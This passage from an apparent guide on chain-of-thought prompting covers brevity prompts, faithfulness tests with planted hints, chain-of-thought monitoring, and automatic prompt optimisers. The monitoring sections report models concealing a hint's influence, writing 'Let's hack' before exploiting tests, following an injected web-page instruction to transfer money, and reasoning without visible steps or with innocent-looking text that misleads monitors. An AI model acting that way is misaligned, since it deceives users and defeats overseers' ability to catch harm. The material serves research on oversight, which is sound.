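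That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Lee and colleagues tested each threshold on the same responses they had fitted it to, and a question that the model always gets right counts as perfectly predicted. Their results also include clear exceptions to the idea that only length matters. GPT-4o mini scored 92.0% on GSM8K with 77 tokens of numbers and equations, but 72.8% with 121 tokens of abbreviated words. The style of a short draft can evidently matter a good deal, at least when it makes the text hard for the model to use.

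If the thresholds are roughly right, though, current prompts produce much longer responses than necessary. GPT-4o could reach its best GSM8K accuracy with an average of 24 tokens per question, compared with 190 when prompted to "be concise". But each response would have to be exactly as long as its question requires, and nobody knows that length in advance.

TALE asks the model to estimate that length first. In Lee and colleagues' test on MMLU-Pro mathematics, GPT-4o did slightly worse with TALE than with the prompt to drop grammar, and used more tokens. Its response lengths under TALE matched the thresholds no better (a rank correlation of 0.51, against 0.54 with the prompt to drop grammar). Models already write less on easier questions, so asking them for a budget first did not help here.

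### Is there a best length?

Reasoning beyond the minimum length could be merely wasteful, or it could lower accuracy. *When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy rises with the number of steps and then falls. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) attributes the fall partly to errors that build up over many steps. *Critical Thinking* (2025) also reports a "critical length" at which accuracy peaks, across ten reasoning tasks and a range of models.

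The best reasoning length depends on the task and the model. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), the best length for Qwen2.5 7B rose steadily from GSM8K through the five difficulty levels of MATH, while more capable models settled on shorter reasoning. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also derives from theory that larger models have shorter best lengths. In its experiments on AIME problems, no single length was best for the whole set, and the hardest problems had no clear peak. Wu and colleagues therefore advise matching the length to the task and the model. A length limit tuned on GSM8K will probably be too short for competition mathematics.

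*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) had models answer each question several times, then compared the shortest, the longest and a random chain. Choosing the shortest raised accuracy on mathematics by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 points over the random choice, depending on the model, and choosing the longest lowered it substantially.

Making a model write less doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. A model that starts down a bad path often writes more as a result, and then the length is a symptom of the failure. Wang and Reid's pairs of same-plan solutions help separate the effect of length from the effect of a bad plan. For the smaller version of Qwen3 that they use as an example, longer solutions were clearly less accurate in the raw samples, but the link almost disappeared once the plan was the same. Across 13 reasoning models trained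 independently of DeepSeek's, the longer solution in a pair was only 0.5 points less accurate on MATH.

Some weaker models did benefit from the fuller version. Mistral 7B, an ordinary model, was 7.9 points more accurate on GSM8K with the longer solution of each pair. This fits the large losses Xu and colleagues saw when small models wrote drafts. Weak models may need the connecting prose that strong models can leave out with little loss of accuracy.

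### Brevity prompts on reasoning models

The early tests of Chain of Draft used models that wrote a few hundred tokens at most. Reasoning models write thousands, so they have more to cut, but a sentence in the prompt may not change how they were trained to respond.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEER*, asked seven open reasoning models to reason as concisely as possible on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval (164 tasks) and MBPP (378). Five of the models show the range:

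| Model | HumanEval, length | HumanEval, accuracy | MBPP, length | MBPP, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −15.9% | +2.4 points | −0.2% | −1.9 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −9.8% | +0.6 | −20.9% | −5.6 |
| QwQ 32B | −5.4% | 0.0 | −7.8% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | −30.9% | +3.1 | −30.5% | +3.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −50.5% | +4.9 | −48.7% | −2.6 |

The same sentence halved the length of one model's reasoning and barely affected another's. Huang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b may respond best because it has a built-in setting for reasoning length, but it also wrote far less than the others to begin with. The changes in accuracy are hard to interpret. On HumanEval, 4.9 points is eight tasks, and the scores of five of the seven models rose or fell by less than that on both sets.

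Shorter reasoning can help these models finish before they reach the token limit. Huang and colleagues stopped each response at about 16,000 tokens. In their wider tests, 3,298 responses reached this limit, and at least 86% of those were stuck in repetitive loops. A brevity prompt that prevents some of these loops lets the model finish answers it would otherwise have failed to give, which may explain part of Qwen3's gain. On other tasks, the same kind of prompt hurt accuracy. It lowered one model's accuracy on mathematical programming from 63.7% to 55.6% and shortened its reasoning by only 15%.

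The loss of accuracy also depends on how hard the problem is. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, sorted mathematics problems by how long a model reasoned about them without a limit. On problems where gpt-oss-120b had used more than 10,000 tokens, both Chain of Draft and TALE scored below ordinary prompting. Chain of Draft often lost accuracy on the harder problems with other models too, including Gemini 3 Pro.

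Zhao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which puts short notes from previously solved problems into the prompt. They also tested Chain of Draft without exemplars, the condition in which Xu and colleagues had already found it weak. But the sorting probably favours the brevity prompts, because some problems count as hard only because the ordinary run went astray, which a fresh run is less likely to do. Hard problems are also rare. The model averaged 1,257 tokens per problem, so at most about one in eight can have taken more than 10,000. An average over the whole set can therefore hide a serious loss on the hardest problems.

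Even with a short-draft prompt, a model writes some reasoning it doesn't need. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, used a looser version of the prompt, with ten words per step and two exemplars, on Qwen3 4B. They then added software that repeatedly asked the model for its current answer and stopped it when its confidence was high, or had stayed low and unsteady for too long. This used fewer tokens than the short-draft prompt alone. With an ordinary prompt, the software cut total tokens by 29% across four benchmarks and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. The method requires control over generation, which users of a commercial API generally don't have.

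In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) measured how much reasoning Qwen3.5 9B does after its answer stops changing, by interrupting it every 2,048 tokens and making it answer. On two large sets of problems, 54% and 64% of the reasoning came after that point. But the point can be identified only afterwards. Stopping as soon as three answers in a row agreed lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on the easier set and 9.2 on the harder one, because the model often revises an early answer.

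Training removed surplus tokens with less harm to accuracy than stopping the model early did. Lorup fine-tuned the model mainly on its own shortest correct solutions. On 8,983 new problems, it then used 66% as many tokens as the original model and scored 82.0%, compared with 82.2% for the original. The concise model fell noticeably behind only when both models could use up to 80,000 tokens. It then solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems, with most of the gap in competition mathematics. The same training reduced token use by only 1% to 4% on Olmo 3 7B, which was less wordy to start with.

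### Choosing a length for a given cost of error

A rough calculation settles many cases. If a prompt produces T tokens at a price of c each, is right with probability A, and each wrong answer costs L, the expected cost per question is

c × T + L × (1 − A)

When the shorter prompt is less accurate, it is cheaper overall only if a wrong answer costs less than

L* = c × (T_long − T_short) / (A_long − A_short)

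Suppose output costs $10 per million tokens. The results above then give these break-even points:

| Model and task | Longer prompt | Shorter prompt | Tokens saved | Accuracy lost | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | Full steps, with exemplars | Drafts, with exemplars | 161 | 4.3 points | 3.7 cents |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GSM8K | Full steps, no exemplars | Drafts, no exemplars | 175 | 24.9 points | 0.7 cents |
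| GPT-4o, MATH | "Think step-by-step" | "Do not use proper grammar" | 348 | 4.0 points | 8.7 cents |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MATH | "Think step-by-step" | "Only use numbers or equations" | 201 | 11.0 points | 1.8 cents |

An error that a person has to find and correct costs much more than any of these amounts, so the money saved by short drafts rarely justifies a measurable loss of accuracy when the full steps run to only a few hundred tokens. Short drafts are worth using where accuracy holds up, as it did on the sports questions, or where time matters more than money. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's drafts saved 3.2 seconds per question, or about 74 seconds for each extra error.

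The case for short drafts is stronger when full reasoning runs to thousands of tokens. At the same price, saving 4,000 tokens per question saves 4 cents. If that lowers accuracy by one percentage point, it is worthwhile only when an error costs less than $4. With a reasoning model, it makes sense to try lowering the effort setting first, then a prompt asking for brevity. The saving has to be measured by the provider's count of reasoning tokens, because the prompt may shorten only the visible answer.

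Comparing the accuracy of prompts requires enough test questions. With 100 per prompt, chance alone could easily produce or hide a four-point gap. Scoring the hardest questions separately also helps, because brevity reduced accuracy most on those in the 2026 tests.

If a program can check the answers, as tests can for some code, the user doesn't have to choose one response length for every question. Lee and colleagues had the model answer directly first and write out steps only when a perfect checker rejected the answer. This was more accurate for its length than any single prompt they tried. With GPT-4o's figures for GSM8K, starting with a short draft and using full steps only for the 8.9% of questions the draft gets wrong would take about 62 tokens per question (43.9 + 0.089 × 205.1), compared with 205 for full steps throughout. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the questions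 that fail are harder and need longer solutions.

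## Judging whether the written steps show how the answer was reached

Written steps can also serve as an explanation. An insurer may read them to see why a model rejected a claim, and a teacher may read them to find where a solution went wrong. Both assume that the steps reflect what determined the answer. Researchers call this property faithfulness, and a response can lack it even when every step is correct.

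### Correct, persuasive and faithful

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a problem that helps to separate faithfulness from two properties that people easily confuse with it. Of all Huhulians, 30% own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 0.30 × 0.24, or 7.2%, of all Huhulians have at least four. Suppose the prompt also mentions which answer a professor favours, and this remark alone determines the model's answer.

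| Professor's answer | What the model writes | The one property it has |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2% | ".3, .24, .072, so D" | Correct. The sum is right, but few readers could follow it, and it did not produce the answer. |
| 24% | "The survey found that 24% own four or more sets, which is exactly the group in question." | Persuasive. It reads well but is wrong, and it leaves out the professor. |
| 24% | "The professor says 24%, so 24%." | Faithful. It gives the real cause, which is a bad reason. |

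Anyone can check the arithmetic, and a survey of readers would show which version persuades them. Faithfulness is harder to check because, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge, they have no separate record of the model's real reasoning to compare with the steps. Researchers therefore change the prompt or the steps and see how this affects the answer.

### Planting a hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues added hints favouring one answer to prompts, such as an opinion from a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the hinted answer, but their written steps gave other reasons.

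Young ran a much larger test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, with 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Keep the case if the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Have another model, here Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

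The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches

Five kinds of written hint caused 10,276 switches in roughly 29,900 runs. The judge found an acknowledgement in 7,161 of them (69.7%). The other 3,115 switches were about one in ten of all runs with a written hint.

This rate is much higher than the best-known earlier results. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint and found disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young used the same six kinds and got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, and the hosted model may have changed. The 36-point gap for one model means that a disclosure rate depends on the test as much as on the model.

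In Young's data, the results depend greatly on the judge. A second scoring method searched the reasoning for telltale words, then passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | What the prompt claimed | Disclosed, Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
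| Metadata | Tags around the question give this option as the key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The grading system expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

(The sixth kind of hint moved the target option to position A. It caused only 186 switches, and Young left it out of the comparison.)

The professor hint produced the largest disagreement, probably because the two methods measured different things. The word search counted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. If a chain mentions the professor but then argues for the same option on other grounds, the word search counts it and Claude Sonnet 4 may not. The choice of method also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5 27B came first of the 12 under the word search and panel, with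 98.9%, and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models' faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference. Some answer switches may have happened by chance, since Young asked each question only once with each hint. If a tenth of the switches had nothing to do with the hint, a perfectly faithful model would score only about 90%.

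### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the steps

Hint tests check whether the steps omit a cause of the answer. Lanham and colleagues instead tested whether the written steps affect the answer at all. A 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question, which they then altered in several ways.

In the first test, the researchers cut the chain of thought off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from the part that remained. If the model gives the same answer after the first of four sentences as it does after all four, the other three probably did not determine it.

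In the second, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. In the Huhulian problem, they changed 24% to 20%. The model then reached 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, although the right answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%. Because the mistake changed the model's answer, that answer depended at least partly on the written steps.

Each test's score is how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the points at which the chain was cut or corrupted. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

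| Task | Score, cutting | Score, mistakes | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Writing out the full chain led to a different answer than answering without one in more than 60% of cases on algebra, but in less than 10% on school science. Steps can also change answers without improving them, as they did on LogiQA.

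The low score for ARC Easy is weak evidence of unfaithful steps. A model that is right 96% of the time both with and without steps must give the same answer in at least 92% of cases, whether or not the steps affect its answers. Lanham and colleagues also point out that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful. For example, a person who sees at once that 7 × 8 is 56 can still explain truthfully how they know.

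The same difficulty affects their best-known finding, that larger models are less faithful. On seven of the eight tasks, after writing steps, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. This shows that the larger model depended less on its steps, but not necessarily that the steps described its reasoning less truthfully.

Their third test looked for information hidden in the wording. Another model, which could not see the question, paraphrased the start of each chain, and the first model continued from there. Accuracy hardly changed on almost any task, so the benefit probably came from what the steps said and not from a private code. (A fourth test, with rows of dots in place of the steps, found no benefit in this model.)

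### The effect of the last line

Many chains end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24." Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that tests that corrupt the steps may mainly detect where that sentence appears.

Garcia took correct solutions to GSM8K problems, changed the numbers and operations in one third of each, and asked Qwen2.5 3B to answer from the altered solutions. Corrupting the first or middle third did not lower accuracy. Corrupting the last third lowered it from 97% to 21%, but most of that drop seems to come from corrupting the sentence that states the answer. When Garcia removed that sentence and kept the rest of the reasoning, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

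In another experiment, Garcia kept the reasoning correct but changed the answer in the last line:

| Model | Right, correct last line | Right, wrong last line | Gave the wrong line's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Phi-4 14B | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 96% | 94% | 1% |

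The effect is almost absent in the largest model, but this result comes from a single model on 100 questions. The effect also depends on the set-up. Qwen2.5 7B gave the answer from the wrong line every time in one version of the test and 59% of the time in another. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a heading before the question, the rate fell from 59% to 2%.

Even so, Qwen2.5 3B evidently worked towards the answer as it wrote its own solutions. When Garcia interrupted it during writing, it was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three and 56% at the end. But a model given a finished solution tends to take the answer from the last line, perhaps because it treats that line as the result it has to report.

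Garcia concludes that a corruption test needs three controls: measuring accuracy on the question alone, noting where the chain states its answer, and corrupting each part of the chain in turn. Rerunning the test without the answer sentence then shows how much of the effect came from that sentence.

This criticism applies less to the original mistake test than Garcia suggests. Garcia changed steps in place and kept the later text, whereas Lanham and colleagues had the model regenerate the rest of the chain after the mistake, including the final line. The criticism applies more to their cutting test, since removing the last sentence often removes the answer too.

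Wang and Reid object that all tests with edited steps show how a model responds to unfamiliar text, which may differ from how it uses its own. They compared 335 rewritten solutions with what the target model would have written itself. The first token differed in every case, even when the same model had rewritten the solution under a different prompt.

### When the answer depends on the steps

Another problem, raised by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, is that most of these tests use questions a model could answer without writing anything. A model doesn't need to write out any steps to copy an option that a professor recommends, so its failure to mention the professor is weak evidence of what it would leave out on a task that requires a long series of dependent steps.

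On such a task, a transformer has to store intermediate results in the text, which Korbak and colleagues call a necessity to think out loud. With a propensity to think out loud, the model tends to write its reasoning down but could solve the task without doing so. Reading the steps is more reliable when writing them is necessary, because information the model needs must then be somewhere in the text.

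Even when a model needs written steps to reach an answer, those steps may not fully show how it got there. They could contain the needed results in a form that people can't interpret, although models trained on human language mostly write in the ordinary way. The model can also leave out other influences on its answer. For example, it may need to write out a loan calculation but not mention a remark that made it choose a higher interest rate.

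The 2023 results partly support this. Steps raised accuracy most on AQuA, and altering them also changed the answer most there. But LogiQA showed the second-largest effect from both kinds of alteration, so an answer can depend on the steps even when they barely improve accuracy.

The set of tasks that require written steps is also shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out any steps. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. A written solution to a 20-minute problem was good evidence of how those earlier models reached the answer, but it isn't for GPT-6 Astra, which can solve such problems without writing any steps.

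OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better base models, meaning those that predict text more accurately before any training in reasoning. If that is right, the trend will probably continue as models improve. Both results show that a new model can do more without written steps, but neither measures how often it leaves out something that mattered.

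### Reading the steps for oversight

Faithfulness matters most to people who want to catch a model doing something harmful. Korbak and colleagues describe monitors, usually other language models, that read a model's reasoning and flag suspicious passages. A monitor can then block the model's action or send it to a person for review.

Written reasoning sometimes makes it easy to see why a model acted as it did. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and one example of reasoning reads "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The second example reveals an attack hidden in a web page, which might be hard to recognise from the payment alone. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

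A monitor can work with incomplete reasoning, because one revealing sentence may be enough to warn of a problem. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues therefore propose measuring how well a monitor performs instead of whether the steps are a full account.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its runs, and the monitor flags 70% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. About a quarter of flagged runs would involve misbehaviour (0.007 / (0.007 + 0.0198) = 26%), so each flag is worth investigating. Among unflagged runs, the rate of misbehaviour falls from 1% to about 0.3%. Reading the steps removes much of the risk here, but an unflagged run may still contain misbehaviour. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports that innocent-looking reasoning can even mislead a monitor.

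The outlook for monitoring models through their written reasoning worsened during 2026. *GPT 5.5* (thezvi), a review of that model's documentation, found its reasoning about as easy to monitor as that of earlier models. By September, safety researchers were saying that GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in AISI's tests, some faster than expected.

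### Prompted reasoning, trained reasoning and summaries

The steps that an ordinary model writes when prompted are part of its output, which developers usually train to look helpful and harmless, so the steps may look that way too. Reinforcement learning on final answers, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, does not score the content of the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore expect reasoning trained this way to contain things that the model would leave out of an answer, including an intention to misbehave.

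The separation is incomplete because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. Training that makes answers look good can also make the reasoning look good. Some developers also directly reward features of the reasoning, such as using a single language or being shorter.

Young cites some evidence that reasoning models disclose hints substantially more often than ordinary models, but the comparison covered only expert opinions on MMLU questions. The results from 2023 and 2026 can't show whether trained reasoning leads to more disclosure, because Lanham and colleagues edited the steps of a prompted model, while Young tested trained models with planted hints. A better test would use a model whose reasoning can be switched on and off, prompt it for steps when reasoning is off, and plant the same hints in both conditions.

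The judgment also depends on how much of the reasoning users can read. Users who run an open model such as DeepSeek-R1 can see its raw reasoning, whereas OpenAI's API withholds it, and some products show a summary instead. A summary may omit the sentence that mattered most to the answer, so it needs a separate test.

Final answers reveal less about a hint's influence than the reasoning does. Young searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words connected with the hint. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained such words, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%, so a user who saw only its answers would not have learned about the hint. Young describes this as suppression, though an answer that gives little more than a letter has no room to explain how it was reached.

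Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether companies should publish raw reasoning. Publishing it would let users report problems they noticed, but companies might then train the reasoning to avoid embarrassment, which would make it less informative.

### Can a reader learn as much from a short draft?

The short draft "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8" is easy to check, and each number may well have helped produce the next, so it can be as faithful as a full explanation of the same sum. But it is harder to understand because it doesn't say what x stands for or why the model subtracted. For an insurance claim, the draft "policy lapsed, reject" may be true and still omit the manager's note that decided the outcome.

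Longer reasoning is not necessarily more transparent. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that chains that didn't disclose a hint tended to be longer than those that did. Among Young's 12 models, gpt-oss-120b typically used 951 reasoning tokens and had a disclosure rate of 84.9%, while OLMo 3 7B used 3,818 and had a rate of 56.9%. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't show how writing less would affect a single model's disclosure rate.

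Other evidence suggests that shortening the reasoning does make models harder to monitor. Winsome Marketing, summarising OpenAI's tests, reports that more reasoning tokens generally made models easier to monitor. Korbak and colleagues warn that penalising length during training might make a model skip important steps. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) worked with a model whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after it was trained to compress it. They partly reversed this with further training that rewarded reasoning containing information about the model's output.

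These results don't cover Chain of Draft, which changes only the prompt. Its limit of five words per step might remove mentions of a hint, or only restatements and connecting phrases. A user can find out by planting the same hints under the full-step and draft prompts, then measuring both the disclosure rate and the number of answers the hint changed without being mentioned. Suppose that in 100 runs with full steps, the hint changes 20 answers and the steps mention it in 14 of those cases. In 100 runs with drafts, it changes 40 answers and the drafts mention it in 28. The disclosure rate is 70% both times, but the number of answers changed without disclosure doubles from 6 to 12.

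## Searching for a prompt automatically: propose, score and select

A prompt optimiser is a program that has a language model write candidate prompts, scores each one on example tasks and keeps the best. It can try dozens or even thousands of wordings, while someone rewriting a prompt by hand might try five or ten. The proposer model writes the candidates, and the target model is the one whose prompt needs improving. The same model can serve as both.

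### The problem in symbols

Let ρ be a candidate prompt, and let (x, y) be a question and its right answer, drawn from the kind of questions the prompt is meant for. The target model M keeps the same weights throughout. The aim is to find

ρ* = the prompt ρ that maximises E[ s(M(ρ, x), y) ], using at most B rollouts

Here s is the score of a response, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. E is the average over all such questions and over the random variation in the model's responses. A rollout is one run of the target model on one question. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) states the objective without a budget, and *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) adds the limit B.

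Nobody can calculate this average exactly, because it includes questions no one has asked yet. The program estimates it as the share of n validation questions that the target model gets right with ρ. The highest of many such estimates partly reflects luck, so the winning prompt still needs a test on a holdout set of questions that the search never used.

### Why gradient descent does not apply

Training adjusts a model's weights by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error. The method doesn't work on the words of a prompt, because there is no word 1% of the way from "solve" to "check".

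A "soft prompt" replaces the words with the lists of numbers that a model uses internally, which an optimiser can then adjust. This requires access to the model's internal calculations, and people can't read the result. A closed model's API returns only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens, so the optimiser has to send a prompt, see how well it scores and try another.

Random guessing would almost certainly fail, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, nearly all of them gibberish. A proposer model makes the search practical because nearly everything it writes is at least a plausible instruction.

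### A small search

Suppose the task is to solve school word problems. A basic search has four steps:

1. The program shows the proposer five solved problems and asks what instruction would lead someone to those answers.
2. It repeats the request until it has 20 different candidates.
3. It runs the target model on the same 50 validation problems with each candidate and counts the right answers.
4. It keeps the candidate with the most.

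Four of the 20 results might look like this:

| Candidate | Right out of 50 |
|---|---|
| "Give only the final number." | 15 |
| "Solve the problem." | 33 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 38 |
| "List the quantities you know, then work towards the answer." | 40 |

The search takes 20 × 50 = 1,000 rollouts, plus 20 calls to the proposer. Chen reports a real run of this size, with 1,020 calls in total. At $10 per million output tokens, 1,000 responses of 200 tokens cost $2. If the target is a reasoning model that generates 5,000 tokens per response, they cost $50.

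The program can save rollouts by dropping weak candidates early. If it tries all 20 candidates on ten problems and only the best five on the other 40, it needs 400 rollouts instead of 1,000. But it may drop a good candidate that does badly on the first ten problems.

### Generate and rank, or learn from past scores

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), from Zhou and colleagues, is close to this small search. By default it draws 50 candidates and ranks them, running more rollouts on the promising ones. With text-davinci-002, its instructions matched or beat human-written ones on each of 24 simple language tasks, such as making a word plural. Zhou and colleagues also tried having a model reword the best candidates for further rounds. Quality levelled off after about three rounds and the top prompt usually stayed the same, so they left this step out by default.

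*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the proposer more information. Its method, OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), shows the proposer the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, along with three sample problems, and asks for a new prompt that will score higher. Each round adds at most eight new prompts. The list runs from the lowest score to the highest, which worked better than the reverse order, possibly because models tend to imitate whatever comes last in their input.

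OPRO's prompts beat human-written ones by up to 8 points on GSM8K and up to 50 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks. But its search was much larger than the small example. OPRO scored each prompt on about 260 problems, 3.5% of GSM8K's training set, and ran for 200 rounds by default. With 8 prompts per round, a full run could take more than 400,000 rollouts (200 × 8 × 260).

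### Mutation and crossover

Evolutionary methods keep a population of prompts and create new ones from those that score well. In *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes the new prompts. In crossover, it combines two parent prompts. For example, it might combine "List the numbers you need" and "Solve the problem in stages, then check it" into "List the numbers you need, then solve the problem in stages". In mutation, it rewords the result.

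The simpler version of EvoPrompt picks parents with a probability proportional to their scores:

probability of choosing prompt i = sᵢ / (s₁ + … + s_N)

A prompt that scores 80% is therefore only a third more likely to become a parent than one that scores 60%, which keeps some variety in the population. A second version, based on differential evolution, rewords only the parts where two prompts differ, on the reasoning that wording shared by two surviving prompts is probably useful. On a test of telling opinions from facts, rewording everything instead lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 69.9%.

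With GPT-3.5 on 22 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the simpler version of EvoPrompt beat the baseline by an average of 2.5 points, and the differential evolution version beat it by 3.5. The baseline prompt combined "Let's think step by step" with three worked examples, which makes it stronger than a bare instruction. Each GPT-3.5 result comes from a single run.

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolves both prompts and the instructions for changing them. It pairs each task prompt with a "mutation prompt", such as a request to rephrase the instruction. The program compares two members of the population on 100 questions, then overwrites the loser with an altered copy of the winner. Sometimes it also has the model rewrite the mutation prompt. With a population of 50 over 20 to 30 generations, the winning prompt was the single word "SOLUTION", which reached 83.9% on GSM8K with PaLM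 2-L, a large Google model.

The two Google DeepMind teams disagree about whether a proposer can use scores. Fernando and colleagues found in early trials that the model could not make use of them and copied existing prompts, so they left the scores out. Yang and colleagues found that removing the scores made OPRO worse. Their proposer was also given worked problems, which may have made the scores easier to interpret, but neither team tested this directly.

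### Written criticism

APE, OPRO and the evolutionary methods mostly learn how often a prompt fails, not why. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced ProTeGi, which puts the failures in front of a model:

1. Run the current prompt on 64 examples and collect the errors.
2. Show a model four errors at a time and have it describe what is wrong with the prompt.
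3. Have the model edit the prompt to fix each problem, then paraphrase the edited versions.
4. Score a sample of the new prompts, keep the best four and repeat. Keeping several at once is called beam search.

The name stands for Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients. The criticism is called a gradient because it indicates how the prompt should change, as a gradient does for a model's weights. The comparison is loose, because the criticism is only a model's guess about the cause of an error, while a gradient is calculated exactly. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) disputes the comparison in its title. Later optimisers extend the idea by using the full record of a failed run.

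ProTeGi also chooses carefully which candidate to test next. One rule it can use picks the prompt with the highest value of

average score so far + c × √(log t / N)

where t is the number of tests so far, N is how many of them used this prompt, and c sets how much the search favours prompts it knows little about. Suppose prompt A has scored 70% on 40 questions and prompt B 66% on 10, with c = 0.2. A's value is 0.76 and B's is 0.79, so the program tests B next. B has the lower average, but its true accuracy is much less certain.

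Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi with gpt-3.5-turbo on classification tasks: detecting hate speech, false statements, Arabic sarcasm and attempts to get round a model's rules. It improved on the starting prompts by an average of 15.3% and on an APE-style search by 3.9%. A more precise definition of "sarcasm" can help a great deal in tasks like these, so the results don't show that criticism finds better instructions for reasoning. The reported scores are also the best among the final candidates, which makes them somewhat optimistic.

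### Is the longer search worth it?

Yang and colleagues compared OPRO with generating 50 candidates in a single round. On GSM8K, none of the 50 beat the starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8% on the test questions. By its fifth round, after about 40 candidates, OPRO had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%. So the feedback helped a lot here, even with a similar number of candidates. Repeated rounds may have added little to APE because its later rounds only reworded good prompts and gave the proposer no scores.

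ProTeGi's gain from repeated rounds was smaller. On three of its tasks, the full method scored 0.85, 0.67 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a single round scored 0.80, 0.63 and 0.87. With 150 test examples per task, differences of this size are not very reliable.

Chen ran a more systematic check on StablePrompt, an optimiser that trains its proposer by reinforcement learning during the search. Chen switched off the training and left the rest of the search unchanged, with the small open model Gemma 1.1 7B in both roles. On two groups of classification tasks, the simpler search scored within half a point of the original, at about a third of the cost because it could run on cheaper hardware. Training the proposer did raise scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions from 54.1% to 55.9%, and on open-ended tasks from 60.7% to 63.0%. Generating and ranking prompts is therefore a sensible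 first attempt and a baseline that more elaborate optimisers should have to beat.

### The reasoning phrases that search found

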